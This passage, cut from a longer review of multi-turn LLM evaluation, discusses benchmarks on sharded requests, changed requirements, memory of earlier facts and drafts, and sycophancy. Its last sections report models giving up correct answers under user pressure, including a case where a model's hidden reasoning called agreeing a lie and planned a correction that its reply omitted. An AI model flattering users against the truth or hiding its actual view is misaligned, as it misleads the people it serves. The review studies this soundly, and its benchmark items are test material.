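The pattern doesn't hold for every model. With the domain results combined, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell from 63.0% to 53.9% after a rejected proposal, but only to 60.9% after clarification. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy fell more after clarification, from 61.1% to 54.1%, than after a rejected proposal, when it fell to 58.2%. Extra discussion of any kind may therefore be the bigger problem for some models.

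Accepted changes also hurt performance more in Intent-Eval than revisions did in Tack and colleagues' maths test. The models and tasks differ, but the form of the change may matter too. In Intent-Eval, the user raises an option and then decides on it. When Chen and colleagues put the whole task in one message, models scored 90.9% if the message stated only the revised requirement, and 85.1% if it gave the original requirement, then the proposal and its acceptance.

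### Changes that the user only implies

In all the changes so far, the user says what is changing. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue* (Wang, Zhu and Ning, 2026) studies requests that clash with an earlier requirement without mentioning it. In its example, a user asks for a trip for a wife and children, then requests a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. The user may have forgotten the children, arranged a babysitter or changed the plan. The update rule doesn't resolve the conflict, because the user hasn't said which requirement takes priority.

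In a small preliminary test, 16 models answered messages of this kind without being told to look for conflicts. They pointed out the conflict 19.8% of the time on average, and the best models 31.7% of the time. The other replies mostly followed the latest request. When asked to classify each message as an ordinary continuation, an explicit revision or an implicit conflict, the models recognised 25.0% of the implicit conflicts on average. These figures measure whether models notice a conflict, which isn't quite the same as serving the user well. A reply that suggested an early jazz show with a children's menu without mentioning the conflict would count as a failure, though many parents would be happy with it.

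Models can also err in the opposite direction. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes a user who first says she prefers savoury food. She later mentions trying nearby bakeries, and finally says she now likes sweet things too, but she never withdraws her first statement. The paper reports that models rely too heavily on old preferences, whether settled, doubtful or out of date.

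The two findings are compatible. In the travel example, the new information is a direct request, and models follow it but neglect the earlier requirement. In the food example, it is a passing remark, so models follow the older, more explicit statement. A tester who includes implied changes can't tell from the wording alone which instructions are active. It would be safer to ask several people what the user now wants and score only the replies on which they agree.

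## Requests given in pieces over several turns

People often start with a vague request and fill in the details over several turns. The later details don't cancel or replace the earlier ones, so a good final answer has to combine them all. If a model overlooks one piece of a maths problem, it gets the answer wrong. A standing instruction is different because it applies to each reply separately, so a model can break it in one reply and follow it again in the next.

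In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how well models combine the pieces of a request. They took tasks with known answers and compared a model's score when it received the whole task at once with its score when a simulated user revealed the task bit by bit. A revised version of the paper appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

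### A maths problem in five pieces

A *sharded instruction* is a complete request split into pieces, or *shards*, that the user reveals over several turns. One example comes from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour for a fight with his sister, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. How long will it take him to have 60 snowballs? Eight snowballs melt each hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours.

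| Shard | What the user reveals | Answer the model could work out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user wants to know when Jay will be ready for the fight | None |
| 2 | The fight is with Jay's sister | None |
| 3 | Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour | None |
| 4 | Jay wants 60 | 3 hours |
| 5 | 2 melt every 15 minutes | 5 hours |

After shard 4, 3 hours is a sensible answer. To succeed, the model has to abandon it one message later.

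A language model created the shards by cutting each task into segments and rewriting them as things a user might say. The first shard states the overall goal, and the rest have to make sense in any order. The researchers then ran each task ten times in its original wording, ten times with the shards joined in one message, and ten times with the joined shards shuffled. They dropped a task if either joined version scored less than 80% of the original's score, then read and edited the remaining tasks by hand.

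It can be hard to tell which shards a model needs. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes a similar benchmark that labels when the user has said enough for the model to answer. Eight people checked its 504 conversations and found that some details listed as necessary only confirmed what a model would assume anyway. For example, if the user had said in shard 5 that none of the snowballs melt, 3 hours would already have been the right answer after shard 4. The researchers shortened the lists and kept 423 conversations.

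### How the simulated conversation runs

In Laban and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It sees the whole task and the conversation so far, and reveals at most one shard per turn. If the tested model asks how fast Jay works, the simulated user can reply with shard 3. The tested model gets no warning that more information is coming.

After each reply, a classifier labels it as an attempted answer or something else, such as a question or a refusal. If there is an answer, another component extracts it and an evaluator scores it. The conversation ends when an answer is correct or the user has no shards left. In a manual check, simulation errors disadvantaged the tested model in less than 2% of conversations.

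Each conversation gets the score of its best answer. A model that answers every message about Jay therefore has five chances, but only one if it receives the whole problem at once. This scoring favours the multi-turn version, so stricter marking can't explain a lower score in that version.

In one conversation, the user asked Llama-3.1-8B for the total calories in Andrew's pastries. The model invented four pastries, including a chocolate croissant, and estimated the calories in each. The user then said Andrew had made 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins, and gave the figures needed to work out their calories. By the end, the model had correctly calculated 40,000 calories for the rolls and 45,000 for the muffins, but it gave 45,000 as its final answer instead of the total, 85,000.

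### What the single-message versions rule out

The main experiment has three conditions. In *Full*, the model receives the original task in one message. In *Concat*, it receives all the shards in one message, as a bulleted list. In *Sharded*, it receives the shards over several turns.

If a model does well in Full and Concat but badly in Sharded, neither the rewording nor information lost in the splitting can be the cause. On average, models scored about 95% as high in Concat as in Full. The 80% filter raised this average by removing the tasks that suffered most from the splitting, but the control needs tasks that models can solve from the shards alone. Three of the weaker models scored only 86% to 92% as high in Concat as in Full, so rewording explains a small part of their decline in Sharded.

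Concat can't show which feature of a conversation causes the rest, because in Sharded the model has to respond before it has the whole request, and its own earlier replies also become part of its input.

### Results for 15 models

The researchers tested 15 models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six kinds of task with 90 to 120 examples each. They ran each example ten times per model and condition, producing more than 200,000 conversations. All the conversations stayed below 20,000 tokens, so every shard was still in the model's input at the end.

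The table shows averages across models, calculated from the published scores, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Full | Concat | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function | 72.1 | 65.6 | 50.6 |
| Write a database query | 87.6 | 80.9 | 35.6 |
| Write calls to software tools | 90.0 | 89.5 | 50.8 |
| Solve a maths problem | 87.1 | 86.2 | 60.4 |
| Write a caption for a table | 35.5 | 35.9 | 24.2 |
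| Summarise about 20 documents, with citations | 21.9 | 21.0 | 14.0 |

Scores were lower in Sharded than in Full for 87 of the 88 combinations of model and task. The size of the drop varied widely, even for a single model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 78.0 to 65.6 on Python functions and from 95.4 to 33.3 on calls to software tools. The scores of the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, fell about as much as those of the other models.

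The paper summarises the drop in two ways that are easy to confuse. Its introduction says that average performance fell from 90% to 65%, a loss of 25 percentage points. Its abstract gives an average relative drop of 39%. For each model and task, the researchers calculated the share of the Full score that the model kept, and then averaged these shares.

A fall from 90 to 65 is a relative loss of only 28%, so the two overall figures can't describe the same set of averages. With each task weighted equally, the published scores average about 66 in Full and 39 in Sharded. That loss of about 27 points is close to the introduction's 25, but 90 is not a typical starting score, because models score poorly on captions and summaries even with a single message. The relative average also gives low scores a lot of weight. Claude 3 Haiku's score on summaries fell from 11.6 to 1.6, which is only ten points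 but counts as an 86% loss.

The decline doesn't affect every task that arrives in pieces. Laban and colleagues also had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate German documents two sentences at a time, and neither model scored lower than when it received the whole document. A model can translate each new pair without revising its earlier translations. The researchers suspect that models struggle most when a new shard can change the entire answer, as melting does in the snowball problem.

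### Repeating what the user has said

If the problem is that information is scattered, repeating it might help. Laban and colleagues tried two ways of doing this on the four tasks with right or wrong answers. *Recap* adds a final message that tells the model its earlier answers were wrong, lists all the shards and asks it to try again. *Snowball* repeats all the earlier shards each time the user reveals a new one.

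| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Concat | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Sharded | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Snowball | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Recap closed about half of the gap between Sharded and Full, and Snowball closed 31% of it for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o. The final message in Recap contains the same shards as Concat, but GPT-4o scored 14 points lower in Recap, even with credit for any correct answer it had given earlier. The earlier turns themselves therefore seem to lower its score.

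Recap is also unrealistic in a product, because developers can't predict which message will be the user's last. Snowball avoids that problem but makes every message longer. A simpler method, telling GPT-4o in its system prompt that the user might not give all the information at once, raised the model's average score by about one point.

### Aptitude and unreliability

Because each model attempts each task ten times, the researchers can also look at how much its results vary. For *N* runs with scores S_1 to S_N,

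average performance P = (S_1 + S_2 + … + S_N) / N

aptitude A = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability U = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude is how well the model performs in its good runs, and unreliability is the gap in performance between its good and bad runs. The researchers calculate both for each task, then average each measure across tasks.

Across the 15 models, aptitude fell from about 76 in Full to 65 in Sharded, while unreliability rose from about 24 to 50. The paper reports these changes as a 16% loss of aptitude and a 112% increase in unreliability, and concludes that models mainly become less reliable. Other papers have repeated this, and *SeDT* (2026) calls it an "unreliability explosion". The percentages exaggerate the contrast because unreliability started much lower. In points, aptitude fell by about 12 and unreliability rose by about 26.

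The measures have a more serious problem on the four tasks where each run simply passes or fails. Suppose a pass scores 100 and a fail scores 0. The ten scores have to be sorted to find a percentile, and a common method then interpolates between neighbouring scores. The 90th percentile lies a tenth of the way from the ninth score to the tenth, and the 10th percentile lies nine-tenths of the way from the first to the second. This gives:

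| Passes in ten runs | Average performance | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 to 8 | 20 to 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 9 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

If the number of runs a model passes falls from eight out of ten to two, its average drops by 60 points, but its aptitude and unreliability stay the same. If the number falls from nine to eight, unreliability rises from 10 to 100.

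Because of this, any decline from near-perfect scores is likely to look like a loss of reliability. Suppose that on every task, a model has a 95% chance of passing each run in Full and a 60% chance in Sharded. Its expected unreliability would rise from about 12 to 96, while its aptitude would stay close to 100. It would be just as reasonable to say the model had become worse at the tasks.

Models still solved many of the sharded tasks in at least some runs, so failure was rarely total. That supports the researchers' advice to start a new conversation when one has gone wrong, preferably with all the requirements in the first message. But the results don't establish that models keep nearly all their ability and lose only consistency. This doesn't affect the 39% drop, because that figure is based on average performance.

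Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's output, didn't remove the variation. At temperature 0, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 in Full and 29.7 in Sharded, even with the simulated user's temperature also at 0. The researchers explain that outputs can still differ slightly at this setting, and that a tiny difference in an early reply can change the course of the conversation.

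### Does the model misunderstand the user?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the cause is a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret them. They separate working out what the user wants from carrying it out:

P(R | C) = sum over possible intents I of P(R | I) × P(I | C)

C is the conversation, R is the reply and I is what the user wants. The first factor is the model's ability to do a clearly stated task, and the second is its ability to infer the task. A model that passes in the Full setting evidently has the first ability, so the researchers attribute its failures on requests given in pieces to a weakness in the second. They think it is reasonable for a model to guess early, because training rewards giving helpful answers more than asking repeated questions. This causes problems when the user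 continues without objecting and the model treats that as approval of its guess.

Their remedy is a *mediator*, a language model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request for a separate assistant to answer. Another model derives a few rules for the mediator by comparing failed conversations with successful single-message versions of the same tasks. One rule is to treat the user as dissatisfied with an earlier solution unless they explicitly approved it. The table shows averages over the four pass-or-fail tasks.

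| Model | Full | Sharded | Sharded with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The mediator recovered roughly 60% of the gap for each model. For GPT-4o-mini, a summary of the conversation raised the score only to 54.7, and a system for storing and retrieving facts raised it to 56.5. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model has to understand how facts fit together as well as remember them.

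The results also show that the gap persisted in newer models and that shard order was not its main cause. Liu and colleagues revealed the shards in a logical sequence, yet GPT-4o-mini's scores were close to the 86.8 and 50.4 that Laban and colleagues reported.

The two explanations are closer than they sound, because Laban and colleagues didn't claim that models lose the ability to do the tasks. Liu and colleagues go further and argue that larger models and better training can't close the gap, because the user's messages lack the necessary information. That is true at the start of a sharded conversation, but by the end the user has revealed every shard, and Concat shows that the shards together contain enough information.

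They also cite a re-analysis of Laban and colleagues' results in which models of all sizes lose about 60% of their performance. In the published results, however, models kept about 60%. Whatever the correct figure, similar losses across models could have several explanations.

The mediator's success doesn't settle the question either. The mediator clarifies what the user wants, but it also keeps the assistant from seeing its own earlier guesses. Either change could explain the improvement.

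### Do people talk like this?

Another objection is that few people would reveal a maths problem one fact at a time. Real users also react to what they read, and if a model invented a chocolate croissant, many would point out that Andrew hadn't made any. The simulated user rarely corrected the model, and its instructions tell it to be lazy, keep its replies short and not ask questions.

Laban and colleagues accept that the conversations are artificial and describe them as a stress test of models, not a picture of how people behave. As evidence that people leave out details, they cite an experiment by Chang and colleagues (2025), in which people received complete instructions to reproduce in a chat and gave all the details only 34% of the time. This shows that incomplete requests are common, but not that people supply the missing details one by one.

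Their main reply is an experiment they call *gradual sharding*. They took 31 tasks with eight shards each, merged the shards to make versions with one to seven shards, and ran all the versions on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

| Number of shards | GPT-4o unreliability | GPT-4o-mini unreliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 32 |
| 2 | 49 | 45 |
| 4 | 65 | 58 |
| 8 | 71 | 56 |

Unreliability rose even when the task was split into only two pieces. The researchers conclude that splitting it further makes little difference. This fits GPT-4o-mini reasonably well, but GPT-4o's unreliability rose by another 22 points between two pieces and eight. The tasks were also more complex than most in the main experiment, which had three to five pieces, so splitting a simpler request in two may raise unreliability less.

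The researchers believe their test probably underestimates the problem in real use. Their simulated user eventually reveals everything, never changes the goal and never gives up in frustration. These are good reasons to expect worse results with real people, but real people could also improve the results by correcting the model. In many real conversations, users also don't give their requests in pieces. In the chats that Huang and colleagues studied, over a third of the later user messages were self-contained requests. The 39% drop is therefore not an estimate of how much worse chatbots perform in ordinary conversations.

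### Training that closes the gap

In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) used a two-stage method to test whether a model can learn to handle sharded tasks from its own answers to complete ones.

The first stage trains the model on sharded maths problems. In these examples, the model waits or asks for a missing detail until the user has revealed everything. The final answers are correct answers that the same model wrote in Concat. This stage teaches the model not to guess, but also makes it too reluctant to answer.

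In the second stage, the original model acts as a teacher for the version in training, the student. The teacher receives all the shards in one message, while the student receives them over several turns, along with its own replies. Training moves the student's probabilities for each next token of the final answer closer to the teacher's. Both have the same information at that point, so the remaining difference between their probabilities comes from how they received the information.

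The researchers measured success with a recovery rate:

recovery = (Sharded after training − Sharded before) / (Concat before − Sharded before)

| Model | Concat before | Sharded before | Sharded after | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 | 76% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 | 82% |
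| Phi-4-14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 | 75% |

Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.6 with the first stage alone, 60.0 with a version of the second stage that used prewritten replies in the middle of the conversation, and 71.7 with the full method, which used the model's own replies. The smallest model improved but lost 7.6 points in Concat. The others lost at most 4.4 points in either single-message condition.

These results are strong evidence against Liu and colleagues' claim that training can't close the gap. But they support the other half of the argument, that the models could already do the tasks, because the models learned only from their own answers.

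The improvement also carried over to database queries and calls to software tools after a small amount of extra training. Phi-4 rose from 38.5 to 82.2 on sharded database queries, close to its original Concat score of 85.0. On tool calls it rose from 29.9 to 89.0, well above its original Full score of 74.5. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the extra training, which taught the model the strict output format, so not all of the gain came from handling conversations better.

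The models were small, and both training and testing used a simulated user who always supplies the missing details. Waiting for those details works better in this test than with a user who wants a rough answer now. In a preliminary check, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy stayed about the same when the simulated user gave false values and corrected them later. In similar work by other researchers, *MAIGO* (2026) also trains a model on its own outputs and compares methods in the Full and Sharded conditions, with the same simulated user and turn limit.

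### When the model has to look things up

In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) extended the test to systems that search a collection of documents before each reply. They split 750 questions that require facts from several documents into pieces, and ran 1.5 million conversations with ten models and seven search methods, plus a version without search. One question asks who married a man who starred in the television series *Marcus Welby, M.D.* In the sharded version, the user asks this in a way few people would, first wanting to know who married someone, then saying that the husband starred in something, and finally naming the series.

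The F1 score measures how many words the answer shares with the correct one. When the search used all the user's messages so far, the average score was 5.1 points out of 100 (11.7%) lower in Sharded than in Full. When it used only the latest message, the average score was 16.3% lower.

Handa and Azad used Concat to divide the loss into two parts. A negative number in the table means scores improved. The second row is calculated from their results for the individual methods.

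| Search method | Loss from rewording (Full to Concat) | Loss from several turns (Concat to Sharded) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Average of all seven | 5.8 | −0.6 | 5.1 |
| BM25, which matches keywords | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| HippoRAG, which first picks out names and other key phrases | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |

On average, the rewording accounts for the entire loss, whereas in the original experiment Concat scores stayed close to Full. The rewording hurts keyword search most because the list of shards is a poor search query. Spreading the shards over several turns gives the system more chances to find the right documents, which hides some of the loss that the conversation causes.

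Handa and Azad looked for that harm in pairs of conversations where the system had found every necessary document in both Full and Sharded. Scores were still 11.6 points lower in Sharded. The comparison doesn't include Concat, so rewording could explain part of this difference too.

Their results also complicate the finding about reliability. With search, unreliability rose by 6.3 points and aptitude fell by 1.9, which resembles the original pattern, but without search, aptitude fell by 4.0 points and unreliability hardly changed.

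GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest OpenAI model in the study, had the highest scores but still lost 5.4 points on average with search. Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7. Recap recovered 92% to 123% of the gap for the three search methods that first extract names or keywords, a far better result than in the original experiment. It recovered only 7% to 39% for the other four methods, which search with the user's exact wording.

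## Earlier facts, earlier drafts and the model's own earlier answers

Earlier turns can limit a reply even when the user has set no rule and isn't adding details to a request. The user may have mentioned an allergy in passing, may want an earlier draft back, or may question an answer that was correct. MultiChallenge tests all three cases alongside standing instructions. Other researchers have built separate tests of whether models use earlier facts and whether they keep correct answers when challenged.

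### The design of MultiChallenge

Sirdeshmukh and colleagues sorted their 273 conversations into four categories. The last column is the average score of the six models they first tested.

| Category | Items | What the last reply has to do | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction retention | 69 | Follow a rule from the first message | 28.8% |
| Inference memory | 113 | Use a fact the user mentioned earlier | 20.9% |
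| Version editing | 41 | Edit or restore the right draft | 18.7% |
| Self-coherence | 50 | Agree with the model's own earlier replies | 25.4% |

In one self-coherence item, the model explains how to set up an e-reader and says to register it after connecting to Wi-Fi. The user later asks whether choosing a book is all that's left now that the device is online. Most of the models agreed, when they should have pointed out that the user still had to register the device.

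Language models wrote the first version of each conversation. A planner received a topic, an invented persona and a description of the category, and drew up a strategy for causing a failure. A second model played the user, and a third, picked at random from six leading models, replied. The planner revised its strategy after each reply until it detected a failure. If none occurred before the turn limit, the researchers discarded the conversation.

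Trained annotators then checked that each conversation fitted its category and seemed natural, and that any failures were fair. They edited or discarded conversations that fell short and wrote the rubric question for each item they kept. Two more layers of review followed. Producing an item this way took 74 minutes on average, compared with 154 minutes from scratch.

The finished conversations average five turns and about 1,200 words, which is short for a modern model. Scores showed no visible trend as the number of turns grew, so the items' difficulty doesn't come from length.

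### Selecting items that models fail

The annotators kept an item only if at least three of six models failed it. The six were GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B. These models had also supplied the replies, and the researchers later ranked them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 41.4%, followed by o1-preview with 37.2%, and GPT-4o came last with 12.5%.

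The paper emphasises that all these models scored below 50%. The selection rule explains part of this, because if no more than three of the six models can pass each item, their average can't exceed 50%. Their actual average was much lower, at 23%.

The rule also puts the six at a disadvantage against other models. Suppose six equally good models each pass half of a large pool of candidate items, and their failures are independent. The rule removes every item that four or more of them pass. On the remaining items, the six average 38%, while a seventh model of the same ability still averages 50%. The real gap is probably smaller, because models tend to fail the same items.

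Sirdeshmukh and colleagues acknowledge this bias, but note that the open-weight models they tested later still scored below Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, and that the best of these open-weight models reached 23.2%. Because of the selection, however, MultiChallenge scores don't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary conversations.

The overall score is the average of the four category scores, so the categories count equally even though they have different numbers of items. One version-editing item therefore has nearly three times the weight of one inference-memory item.

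### Scores before and after February 2026

*MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) replaces the judge used for scoring with Gemini 2.5 Pro because Gemini agreed with human raters more often. It also revises 54 items, about a fifth of the benchmark, by tightening rubric questions and removing cases where more than one reply could plausibly be correct.

Scores from before and after these changes aren't comparable, because the same reply could fail under the old version and pass under the new one. The 41.4% also came from human raters, not from an LLM judge. Testing the same model on both versions would help show how much the changes matter, but none of the original six models appears in an April 2026 copy of the leaderboard maintained by Scale AI, Sirdeshmukh and colleagues' company.

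The revised version does allow comparisons among newer models. The October scores come from Scale Labs, the company's research site.

| Place | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Muse Spark, 75.5% | GPT-6.1 Sol, 82.0% |
| 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71.4% | Gemini 4 Argon, 78.7% |
| 3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 69.2% | Muse Spark, 75.5% |

In March, when the best score was 65.7%, Gupta and Siegel wondered whether models were approaching a soft ceiling at about 66%. All three models in the April column scored above that. The order of the top models is less certain, because the October scores have margins of error of 4 to 5 points and the three ranges overlap.

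A model's settings can affect its score as much as its generation does. On the April leaderboard, GPT-5.1 scored 63.4% with extended reasoning and 51.2% without it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower with reasoning, at 37.2% on its maximum reasoning setting and 56.0% without reasoning.

### Finding the right draft

Suppose the user is writing a dinner invitation with the model's help.

| Draft | What the user asked for | Time | Menu |
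|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An invitation | 7 pm | Soup, lasagne, sorbet |
| 2 | A later start | 8 pm | Soup, lasagne, sorbet |
| 3 | No soup | 8 pm | Lasagne, sorbet |

The user then writes, "Go back to the version from before we changed the time, and add a salad." The correct invitation is for 7 pm and lists soup, lasagne, salad and sorbet. If the model adds the salad to draft 3 instead, the invitation will look fine, but the guests will arrive an hour late.

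Version editing had the lowest average in the original test, and it was still the hardest category in March 2026. Gupta and Siegel report an average of about 38.5% across models and a best score of 57.5%. Gemini 3 Pro, by comparison, scored 82.0% on inference memory. Version editing has only 41 items, so its best score has a margin of error of roughly 15 points, but the low average across many models is harder to attribute to chance.

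They don't test why the category is so hard, but it may be because the model has to work out which draft the user means, copy it accurately and make the new change. If these steps were independent, a model that managed each one 85% of the time would complete all three only 61% of the time. Recalling one fact, such as an allergy, involves fewer steps that could go wrong.

The drafts also resemble one another closely, and similar material is known to mislead models. In *UTILMEM*, Qing, Shi and Vosoughi (2026) gave models all the past conversations they needed to answer a question, then mixed in others that used similar words but were about something else. Fewer than three of these were enough to lower each model's score by a quarter. Unrelated conversations lowered scores less. The problem could well be worse for successive drafts, which may differ by a single word, although the researchers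 didn't test this.

An application may also shorten the history of a long conversation. Huang and colleagues found that summaries of a model's old replies were often good enough for ordinary chats. But in version editing, those replies contain the drafts, so replacing them with summaries could remove the text the user wants back.

### Recalling a fact and seeing that it matters

To suggest a safe dessert, a model needs to have the allergy in its input and identify it as relevant to the request. Many memory tests make the second step easy by asking for the fact directly. *LongMemEval* (2024) is a widely used test of chat assistants' memory across many past conversations. Its questions require a system to find facts, combine them across conversations, reason about dates, use the latest version of a fact, and decline to answer when the information is missing. According to *Beyond Recall* (2026),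 every target answer is a fact that someone explicitly stated in the conversation.

The best systems now do very well on it. *Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) describes a system that reached 95.6% accuracy. It organises past conversations into a timeline, a network of people and events, and a set of documents, then searches all three. Accuracy varied by only 3.4 points across eight language models, which suggests that the search matters more than the choice of model.

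Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, found something similar with a small open-weight model. The model scored 78.0% on a version of LongMemEval when a search tool gave it the ten most relevant old messages, but only 22.2% when it received up to 100,000 tokens of the history itself. The best of six systems that first convert conversations into notes or summaries scored 64.0%.

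Search works well here because a question such as "What am I allergic to?" resembles the message that answers it. But a request for a macaron recipe doesn't resemble the user's earlier message about a tree-nut allergy, because neither mentions the almond flour in macarons.

In *Keep It InMind*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) built 125 tasks around gaps like this. They inserted each fact into a LongMemEval history of 47 conversations, then tested the system with a direct question about the fact and a request that depended on it. GPT-5-mini wrote all the answers.

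| What the model had to work with | Direct question | Request that depends on the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Best simple search of old messages | 97.6% | 16.0% |
| A-Mem, a system that stores linked notes | 100.0% | 9.6% |
| MemoryOS, the best memory system on the dependent requests | 96.8% | 14.4% |
| A short user profile, always in the input | 98.4% | 68.8% |
| The fact itself, placed beside the request | Not tested | 84.0% |

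The last row shows that GPT-5-mini usually had the background knowledge to make the connection. The failures were mainly due to the search not finding the fact, which reached the model's input in at most 12% of the dependent requests. Users could easily miss the problem, because an assistant that correctly names their allergy when asked seems to have remembered it.

Even the low scores in the table overstate how much memory helped. In one version of simple search, the fact reached the model in 0.8% of cases, yet 9.6% of replies passed. Most of those replies must have passed by luck or because the model gave a general warning. The history-removal check reveals the same problem in other tests.

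The tasks are also harder than most real requests. The researchers discarded 700 of 1,000 candidates because the fact and the request were too similar, which removed the cases that search handles best. They didn't penalise unnecessary warnings, so an assistant that mentioned the allergy in every answer could score well. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) studies this opposite error. One of its prompts tells the model to decide, before answering, whether to apply or suppress each preference from earlier conversations.

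Models can also fail even when the fact is in their input. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Locomo-Plus*, gave models an entire long conversation and tested whether they respected constraints that were only implied. For example, a user says they are preparing for an important exam and want to avoid distractions, and much later asks whether to start a new TV series. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 71.8% on ordinary memory questions and 26.1% on questions about implied constraints.

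That 26.1% is far below the 84.0% that GPT-5-mini achieved with the fact beside the request. Part of the difference may arise because the model has to notice the relevant detail among many others, but the models and tasks also differ. Some of the implied constraints are also more debatable than a nut allergy. For example, suggesting one episode as a reward for an evening's study could be good advice.

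### From contradictions to reversals

A model's earlier answers also limit what it can sensibly say next. Researchers first studied this by looking for contradictions, using *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Dialogue NLI (2019) applied this to statements that speakers make about themselves, so "I have two dogs" and "I don't own any pets" would count as a contradiction. DECODE (2021) moved from pairs of sentences to whole conversations. People wrote a final message that contradicted something the same speaker had said earlier, and a program had to detect the contradiction.

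In small talk, consistency is most of what matters, because there are no facts to check when a chatbot says it has dogs. Factual answers also need to be correct, and a model can only correct an earlier mistake by contradicting itself. A contradiction detector can detect that an answer has changed, but not whether the new answer is better.

More recent tests therefore start with answers known to be right or wrong. They test for *sycophancy*, which is agreeing with users at the expense of the truth. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking "Are you sure?" led models to change 4% to 11% of their answers. That figure counts all changes, including any that fixed a mistake. When the user asserted something false, models abandoned 13% to 27.5% of their correct answers.

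### Pressure over 25 rounds

A single challenge may not reveal much about a model that gives way slowly. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user argued with each model for up to 25 rounds. One hundred conversations opened with questions that assumed something false, and another 100 with requests for advice based on a stereotype. The simulated user kept the same position throughout and made a new argument each time, choosing from 23 kinds of fallacy and plain disagreement.

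In one conversation, the user believed that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal electromagnetically and still held that position in round 9, but in round 12 it agreed with the user. Its reasoning, hidden from the user, described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply contained no correction.

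A model fails only if it states the false claim as a general truth in its own voice. Partial concessions don't count.

| Model | False facts: failed by round 5 | False facts: failed by round 25 | Stereotypes: failed by round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 62% |

The figures for false facts include at most eight questions per model on which the first reply didn't state the correct position, so nearly all the failures were reversals. Tang and colleagues suggest that models resisted stereotypes better because training explicitly discourages endorsing stereotypes, but no similar training teaches models to defend a correct fact against a persistent user.

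These results cover whole conversations, so even a 4% independent risk of failure in each round would make about 64% of conversations fail, close to GPT-5.6 Terra's rate. Few people would argue about traffic lights for that many rounds, so the five-round figures are more relevant to ordinary use.

Conversation length only partly explains the high rates. By round 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro had failed in 20% of conversations that followed a fixed script, compared with 50% of those with the simulated user, which responded to each reply. The model's position weakened most often in rounds that used emotional appeals, at 44%, compared with 20% to 26% for the other tactics. But the simulated user chose when to use each tactic, so timing could explain some of this difference.

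Models often abandoned the correct position even though their reasoning still contained it. In the four models whose reasoning the researchers could read, this happened in 50% to 89% of the failures they analysed, depending on the model and type of question, so simple forgetting can't explain those cases.

Claude Sonnet 5 played the user and judged the replies, including its own. A human annotator agreed with 88 of 100 verdicts, which leaves small differences between models uncertain, but not the large rise between rounds 5 and 25.

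### When a model should change its answer

Suppose a user wants to serve a lasagne at 7 pm. It needs to bake for 45 minutes and rest for 15, so the model's reply gives 6 pm as the time to put it in the oven. The correct next reply depends on what the user writes next.

| The user's response | Good answer |
|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 6:00, after checking the sum |
| "I still think it's 6:15." | 6:00, with a reminder about the resting time |
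| "Sorry, the recipe says 60 minutes, not 45." | 5:45 |

The last message contains new information that changes the correct answer. If the model had originally said 6:15, the question "Doesn't it need to rest?" would also be a good reason to change, because it points to a mistake. The model would also have a good reason to change if it found the mistake while checking the sum, even if the user had only asked "Are you sure?"

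An objection without a reason can still be evidence, because people object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. By Bayes' rule,

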